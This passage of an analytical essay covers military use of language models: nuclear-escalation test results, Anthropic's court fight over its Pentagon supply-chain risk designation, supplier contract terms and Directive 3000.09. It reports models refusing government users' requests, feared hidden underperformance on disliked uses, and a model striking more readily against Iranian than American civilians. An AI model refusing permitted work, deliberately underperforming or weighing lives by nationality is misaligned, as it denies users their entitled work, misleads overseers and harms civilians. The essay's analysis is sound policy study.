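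Models' answers also depend on which country they advise. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, since a few states openly threaten early nuclear use. Drinkall did not name the countries in his test, so it could not detect such differences.

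In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, a small, informal test, the columnist Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to save 1,000 of their own civilians with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never struck in 32 attempts when the enemy civilians were American, but struck 27 times when they were Iranian. Doctrine is a less likely explanation for this difference. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern, so it is not a fixed trait of the company's models, but a military buyer would want to find such a preference before deployment.

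### What a buyer can learn from these tests

Two officers who ask a model the same question may get different answers. Jensen and colleagues put each prompt to each model five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A system that showed an officer all five answers would give a more accurate picture of the model's advice than one that showed a single confident recommendation.

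Fixed menus of options also distort results. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of scenarios, the models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. In arms control, whenever a model rejected the menu, its alternative was conditional cooperation, which had not been listed. Simulations also differ from war in that no one suffers, and war games tend to push even human players towards action.

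Test results also go out of date quickly. The nuclear studies used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5, and the suppliers have since released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The studies also tested commercial models, while the Pentagon has a special version of Claude. Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model together with the data, screens, operators, commanders and time pressure that surround it.

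Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers should use open-ended war games to expose failures, but that the games cannot prove a system safe. He is especially wary of games in which a language model is also the umpire, because it then determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. His position fits the evidence well. A model that strikes a refugee camp in a simulation deserves investigation, but good behavior in 30 runs does not justify using a model in a headquarters.

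Tests also reflect their designers' values. EdgeRunner treated a refusal as a failure, while Vals AI treated it as a safeguard. Scale AI helped build the nuclear benchmark and also sells military planning software. In *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the company wrote that AI should not make nuclear decisions, but that position still allows software that advises on them. A buyer should know who designed a test before relying on its score.

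### Company, department or legislature

A company knows best how its model fails, which is a good reason to listen when it warns against a use. But it trains one commercial product for millions of customers. Anthropic told the court that giving up its remaining limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which may be admirable but are the company's own.

The department has a better claim to decide than a company does, because its leaders answer to the president and Congress. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services permit any lawful use. The relevant section of his memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". That heading also expresses values, and opponents can fairly object that the order replaces a company's values with someone else's.

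No setting of a language model is neutral, because the model has to do something with every request. Suppose a planner asks it to rank a railway station and a power plant as targets. Any ranking implies a view about how many civilian casualties a military advantage is worth. If the supplier removes every refusal, the model still ranks the two according to its training and, where the training leaves room, the instructions of whoever wrote the prompt. A rule of zero refusals also rests on a judgement, which EdgeRunner's researchers hold openly, that a soldier's legitimate question always deserves an answer.

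The department can reply that civilian control requires it to replace a company's values with its own. As with Maven's definitions, this is true only if senior officials know what the instructions contain. The department's priorities may also favour whatever is easiest to measure. It says an AI assistant cut the time needed to check information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that saving time does not show that the checks became more accurate.

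If an administration trained military models to share its political outlook, it would be practising what Huntington called subjective control, and the next administration would inherit those models. Training and testing models against settled professional and legal rules comes closer to his objective control. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models with 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. The executive branch writes the last two, so the test relies heavily on the Pentagon's own rules, though those rules apply to every supplier.

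A legislature could set rules that outlast any one contract or secretary. So far, legislators have taken much of their agenda from the companies. Shoker and Dorsey trace bills such as Illinois's SB315, which requires companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", to voluntary commitments that AI companies promoted under the Biden administration. These frameworks have focused on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and have omitted software that helps choose targets. Legislators could require the department to report how each model performed against public rules and which official accepted the result, though they could not sensibly dictate how a model ranks a bridge against a port.

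## Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute over who sets the limits on military use of a language model reached the courts. The Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic drop two clauses from its usage policy, and excluded the company from defence work when it refused.

Much of what is known about the negotiation comes from an order that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. The order begins with undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic to support classified work after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal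 autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, and the department did not treat those terms as a security risk.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Department of War discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses", wording that Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

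Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

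These arguments are of two kinds, one technical and one political. A supplier is well placed to say that its product is unreliable, though that objection no longer holds if the product improves. Whether surveillance law has fallen behind technology is a political question that a legislature would normally settle. Amodei may well be right about the law, but his company has no special authority to fill gaps in it.

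Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they were mostly arguing about who would interpret these terms. For example, if an agency lawfully bought location records on a million Americans and asked Claude to find patterns in them, the department could call this lawful analysis and Anthropic could call it mass surveillance.

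### The ultimatum and the two designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors and that they would never hold a veto over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering.

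He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

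The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to have in military systems and the second that it was too important to do without. Either would have put pressure on Anthropic, which suggests that Hegseth chose them for that purpose and not because he had assessed a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

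At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The bombing of Iran began the next day, when Claude was still in use inside Maven.

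The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page memorandum of reasons 2 March, Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets the secretary keep a risky source out of national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power over the technology they buy.

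In his memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that the company had demanded a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

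The effects of the orders quickly spread beyond the military. The Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others cut off Claude or refused new uses of it. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it. The company told the court that the orders could eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

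A supplier that displeases the Pentagon normally risks its contract, which in this case was worth at most $200 million. Even if "several billion" meant only $2 billion, the designation put ten times as much at risk. A company has no rank to lose, but the penalty Feaver calls *F* can still be large.

### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the 2018 law. On 26 March Lin suspended the orders before her: the president's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under section 3252. Her final ruling on 27 August was almost entirely in Anthropic's favor.

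Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. A company making this claim has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company shows all three, the government must show that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

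Much of the evidence on motive came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had written that Anthropic "delivered a master class in arrogance and betrayal". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the company's risk level rose partly because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought it telling that officials announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process of justifying it.

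Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected this argument, partly because the department had said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. She concluded that accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation. Her reasoning is open to doubt, because a refusal can make a customer distrust everything else a supplier does.

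Her second reason is more persuasive. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave the company security clearances. Nobody mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

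The government also invoked a rule that gives it more freedom to restrict the speech of its employees and contractors than that of the public. Lin held that the rule covers decisions such as ending a contract. The government had gone further by telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, which no ordinary customer can do. Lin added that Anthropic would have won even under that rule.

Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. Lawfare, a website on national security law, traces the provision to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to infect the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence,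 terrorists or other hostile elements.

Anthropic rebutted Michael's claim that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. It gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the department or its contractor has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that the department could no longer trust the company.

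Hegseth had also skipped legally required steps. Before excluding a supplier, a secretary must find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must explain the decision to congressional committees. Neither Michael's memorandum nor the letters to Congress identified any other measure the department had considered. The government conceded procedural errors. This part of the ruling protects civilian control as well as Anthropic, because legislators learn from the letters why a secretary has used an exceptional power.

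Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before acting. Section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. If his order had stood, a firm that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails.

Lin dismissed Anthropic's claim that the president had violated the separation of powers, and its claims against some agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps. Her ruling did not require the department to keep Claude, and she made clear that it may choose any AI supplier.

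### The appeal in Washington

In the other case, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the department obtains AI in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful. In early June the Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

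At the hearing on 19 May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that, setting aside the "crazy rhetoric" and the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, the department would still worry that the model was unpredictable. Sharon Swingle, for the government, emphasised trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

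The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems created a security risk covered by the 2018 law.

The majority gave three main grounds for this (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). First, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it does not want the model to do. Second, these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, the parties had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas military operation. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and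 causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas concluded that the president and the secretary are the ones "who must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

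According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That was the majority's view, and it is hard to reconcile with her vote and her criticism at the hearing, so the word "not" is probably missing from the summary.

### Where the two courts disagree

| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
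|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Section 4713, on technology that agencies buy |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Did Claude present such a risk? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation, government-wide ban and contractor ban unlawful | Designation stands |

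The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. One refers to an adversary, while section 4713 refers more broadly to a "person". Anthropic is plainly not an adversary in the way a foreign spy service is, but it is a "person", so the majority could find a risk under section 4713 without finding that the company was an enemy. However, the section refers to a person who may sabotage or manipulate a product, which is an awkward description of a company that openly refuses a contract term.

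The courts disagreed about the government's motive, and no difference in wording explains why. Lin treated the social media posts as the best evidence of that motive. Katsas's remarks at the hearing suggest he wanted to know whether the government had a sound reason apart from the posts. These two approaches can produce opposite answers from the same facts. A department could have a good reason to drop a supplier and still have acted out of anger, in which case the legal test for retaliation is whether it would have dropped the supplier anyway.

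Just Security proposes that courts defer to the department if it concludes that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, because that is an operational judgement within its expertise. Courts would defer much less when national security is a pretext for punishing advocacy. The rule is sensible, but a court can apply it only after deciding whether there was a pretext, which is what Lin and Katsas disagreed about.

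Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems, including those contractors run for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and a defence contractor may use it in unrelated business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also objects that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress had required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling.

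The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, but the conflict between the two courts gives the judges another reason to take this one.

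### The case against a supplier's veto

The government's argument is strongest when framed in terms of civilian control. Voters choose a president, who appoints a secretary of defense with the Senate's consent. If the two order a lawful operation that depends on a supplier's software, and the supplier's terms forbid using the software for it, an unelected company has limited what the elected government can do. The company may have better judgment than the officials, but their "right to be wrong" would mean little if only generals had to respect it.

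Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement criticising Lin's decision, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objected to a supplier that takes the business and then reserves control over lawful military uses of something the military depends on. The Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* compared Anthropic to a hypothetical Boeing that sold the F-18 with a list of targets the buyer could not bomb.

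Vague terms make the problem worse. "Lethal autonomous warfare" could mean only weapons that choose their own targets, or it could also include software that ranks targets so fast that officers approve nearly all of them. An officer planning a strike cannot wait for lawyers to settle the definition. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to a restriction if the department telephoned in real time to ask. If that is accurate, the company would have decided during an operation whether it could go ahead as planned, and "veto" would be a fair word for that.

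There is little evidence that Anthropic ever used such a power. Lin found nothing in the record showing that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage restrictions. Michael's other example was a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. It was unclear from the record whether the executive was questioning the operation's legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

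The two restrictions were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it would not have known if an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, and it could not have stopped him if it had known. It would probably have learned of a violation from a journalist, as Microsoft did with the Israeli archive. It could then have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model.

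The limits would still have had some force, because government lawyers read contracts and officials usually keep to them. But the Pentagon's own staff would then have enforced a promise their superiors had made. A government gives up some freedom in any contract, and it can decline to sign. The department had worked under these restrictions for two years, so an elected government had accepted them, though it was entitled to change its mind.

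The F-18 comparison is also weaker than it seems, because manufacturers do tell air forces what an aircraft cannot safely do, and nobody considers a maximum speed a veto. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare resembles such a limit as long as it is based on reliability. However, a commander can choose to exceed the speed in the manual in an emergency, whereas he cannot override Anthropic's restriction under the contract.

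The government's strongest remaining worry is that a company that dislikes a lawful use could train its next model to perform that use badly, and that tests might not detect it. At a July hearing that Roger Parloff followed for Lawfare, the government raised the possibility of undisclosed limits in the model. Claude's record of refusals makes the concern reasonable, although at least one known refusal, at the CDC, involved the commercial version. But every supplier of language models could do the same, and a company that accepted "all lawful uses" could do it more quietly. The concern is a better reason to test all models thoroughly than to exclude the one company that published its objections.

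### The case for a right to refuse

Civilian control obliges soldiers to obey officials, but Anthropic is not part of the armed forces. If it refuses a contract term, it loses a sale but does not commit an offence, as an officer does by refusing a lawful order. Officials can still order the operation and use other tools, and Hegseth reminded Amodei that the department had many other vendors. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the department's work to another supplier. Lawfare pointed out that the government does not need extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor.

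On this view, the orders of February and March did not bring any part of the military under firmer control. No officer had disobeyed, and no operation had failed because of the two clauses. Hegseth's ban on contractors gave him power over firms' private dealings, and the president's order applied to agencies with no role in defence. A government that can threaten a company's survival for arguing in public can also discourage others from telling legislators what they know.

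Officials and voters rely on outsiders to raise the alarm when a military system is unsafe, and suppliers' engineers are among the few people who can tell. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned Lin that the orders would discourage "professional debate" about the technology, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. If specialists keep quiet, officials are less likely to find out about a problem, which lowers *p* in Feaver's model. The government would have a larger penalty available but would less often know enough to use it.

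Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Of the 16 outside briefs the court listed, 15 supported the company. That count does not establish who was right, but the briefs show that people could support civilian control without supporting the designation.

*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026), published on the law professor Michael Dorf's blog, contends that the Pentagon's demand would have required the company to create new models to carry out mass surveillance and autonomous attacks. It relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not force a web designer to create websites expressing messages she opposed. The court record weakens this argument, because the two restrictions were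 contract clauses that Anthropic could have deleted without training a new model. The argument would be stronger if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act to order a specially trained model.

Anthropic's position has weaknesses too. The military can easily leave a supplier in principle, but when the dispute came to a head it was a day away from a war in which it would use Claude. Hegseth gave his department six months to phase Claude out, which also suggests how much it depended on the product. When the military cannot quickly replace a supplier, that supplier's refusal limits what officials can do, even if the company never wanted that influence. Anthropic's offer of an orderly handover reduced this problem but could not remove it.

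A seller may also refuse a sale because of its values, as Anthropic partly did. But the public cannot rely on such a refusal, because the company could revise its values next year and a rival could have different ones. Other AI companies accepted the Pentagon's terms or negotiated their own, so Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the military from using a language model for either purpose, which only a law could do.

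The public evidence suggests that the department was entitled to stop buying Claude but had no good reason to call Anthropic a saboteur. It could have declined to renew the agreement, paid for work already done and told Congress why it wanted a supplier with different terms. Officials would have kept control of the decision, and Anthropic would have lost a customer. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives future secretaries a much stronger tool, which they could use against a supplier that warns them about a defect as easily as against one that tries to dictate policy.

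### Whether the Pentagon has replaced Claude

The Pentagon's 180 days ran out on 1 September 2026. Accounts conflict on how far it had got in removing Claude by then. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation and began removing Claude from its systems. But National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, written in April, said the administration was reportedly complying with Lin's injunction and letting government employees and contractors continue to use Claude.

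Both could be accurate, because the government was under two sets of orders at once. Lin's injunction restored the position as it stood before 27 February but expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other suppliers. The section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, because the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend it. One office could lawfully have been removing Claude from a system while another agency was installing it in a different one.

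In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it first released to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA were starting to use it. Amodei held what the company called productive talks with White House officials on 17 April. In late August, according to Lin, the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive areas. She thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. The government might answer that defending computer networks differs from supporting combat, but Lin noted that it had submitted no evidence to explain the difference.

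Before another company's model can replace Claude in a platform such as Maven, it has to be tested, and staff have to learn where it fails. Instructions written for Claude may also produce different answers from the new model. Officers may therefore still rely on Claude after a new model is announced as available.

Anthropic may not know whether the Pentagon still uses Claude, because it cannot see whether the copies already installed are in use. Pentagon officials and the contractors who run the department's platforms could say for certain. A congressional committee could ask them which systems still use Claude, which model has replaced it in the others, and who tested the replacement.

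## "Any lawful use": contracts, Directive 3000.09 and proposals for reform

The companies competing to replace Claude have agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. When a supplier sets no limits of its own, the remaining limits are statutes, the laws of war and the department's internal policies. The department can change its policies without approval from outside the executive branch, so it matters which limits are set by law.

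### Hegseth's January memorandum

The "any lawful use" clause comes from the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) gave its under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to add the wording to every contract for AI services. Hegseth's reason was that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

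Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. One of the seven projects he ordered is to develop AI agents for work ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. He accepted that models would sometimes not do quite what their users intended, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A secretary of defense is entitled to make that judgement, and soldiers have good reason to not want software a year out of date.

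He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and told it to look for "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A usage policy in a signed contract was one of the few limits the department could not waive on its own. Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, is a policy, not a statute, and nothing in the memorandum exempts it from the board's authority.

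### The OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced Anthropic's designation, and published part of the wording. Google extended its contract to classified networks in April, and a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, made the terms public. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* both describe the terms.

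| Subject | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The model should not be used for them, including for target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No domestic mass surveillance without the same oversight and control |
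| Safeguards | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over them | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| The company's power to object | It can end the contract if the department breaks the terms | It has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

Fortune (2026) reported that xAI, Musk's AI company, had accepted terms similar to Google's, as had OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. However, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's. Fortune's description therefore leaves open the most important question about xAI, which is whether the company or the government controls the model's safeguards.

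OpenAI's clause on weapons is weaker than it sounds because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard, so the department could argue that the condition is rarely met. Google's clause reads more like a shared expectation than a prohibition, and the ban on vetoes weakens it further. Google's clause does cover target selection, which OpenAI's does not mention.

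OpenAI got firmer wording on surveillance in an addition of 2 March, which prohibits the "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, even with data bought from commercial brokers. This ban would cover the analysis of purchased location records, the kind of use Anthropic feared. The words "deliberate" and "intentionally" probably still allow analysts to pick up information about Americans incidentally while following a foreign target. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency need a separate agreement.

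OpenAI's published wording names nobody to settle disputes over what these terms mean. The department's lawyers will interpret them first, and in secret. The company can then end the contract or, as long as it runs the safeguards, block the request.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also claims that the contract preserves today's rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons even if the government later loosens them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed that claim within days. The contract's wording only partly supports it. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, which may well hold the department to that version. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so a court could read it as the policy in force at the time.

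OpenAI kept more practical power over military operations than Anthropic had. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs and updates the programs that detect forbidden requests, and has engineers with security clearances working with the department. Anthropic had no such access to Claude once the department had installed it. If officials mainly feared that a supplier might interfere during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried them at least as much as Anthropic's.

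OpenAI argues that its cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these need a model that runs on the weapon itself. This is a reasonable safeguard against such weapons, but a headquarters can still use a cloud model to choose targets.

On 5 June, President Trump responded to the risk of interference with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Google's terms fit this order easily. OpenAI's "full discretion" fits less easily, because a new filter that blocks a type of request could count as a material change. The rule would protect American forces from the kind of cut-off that Ukrainian troops reported at Kherson, but it could also keep a supplier from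 correcting a dangerous fault at once.

The same order requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year and report them to two White House advisers, but the order does not mention Congress. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

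Companies can still decline new work. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive about the classified contract, but the company went ahead with it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the department last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive sets conditions for developing and using weapons with autonomous functions. It does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported at the time of the revision.

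Directive 3000.09 categorizes weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon does too, but a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision deleted "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as a person, so the change made little difference.

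The boundaries are less clear in practice. The directive's examples of a target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against such a formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software chose each target.

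A weapon's category can also change without any change to its hardware. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but its operators make the final decision to attack. It counts as semi-autonomous because of how the military uses it. New instructions or a software update could move it into another category.

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define the phrase. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. They had a point, since a missile-defence crew may have seconds to decide and a planning staff may have weeks. But without a definition, an official can describe almost any arrangement as appropriate.

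Even the department's own statements can mislead. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes an official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That does not fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. Just Security interprets current policy as authorising no offensive weapon of that kind, and knows of no report that the United States has fielded one, but the Pentagon has never said so directly.

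Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service, while a semi-autonomous weapon normally does not need this review. The deputy secretary can waive most of the process "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through it or would need to. The need to protect weapons still in development does not explain why the Pentagon could not give at least a yearly total of reviews and waivers.

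Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version of the directive, and ordered yearly reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hegseth how the department would prevent a hurried rewrite from harming Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). By early December there was no sign in the press of a new version, though the department may have issued one without publicity. The latest public version is therefore the January 2023 text.

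### Why a model that ranks targets may avoid the review

Suppose a command has 400 possible targets. Overnight a language model compares the intelligence on each, ranks them and puts the top 50 on an officer's screen. In the morning the officer approves 45 and assigns a cruise missile to each, and the missiles fly to the coordinates they were given.

The missiles are not autonomous weapons, because an officer chose where each one would go. The model removed 350 possible targets from consideration and the officer removed five, but the model cannot attack anything and is not a weapon in the usual sense. Because no single device selects and engages a target without a person, the senior review required by Directive 3000.09 probably does not apply. Yet a drone that picked one truck out of three by itself would have needed approval from some of the most senior people in the Pentagon.

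Suppose the officer approved all 50 targets with one click. The department might call the list a "specific target group", although 50 unrelated sites in different cities are much less closely connected than the tanks in a formation. Just Security points out that the directive does not explain how closely the members of a group must be connected.

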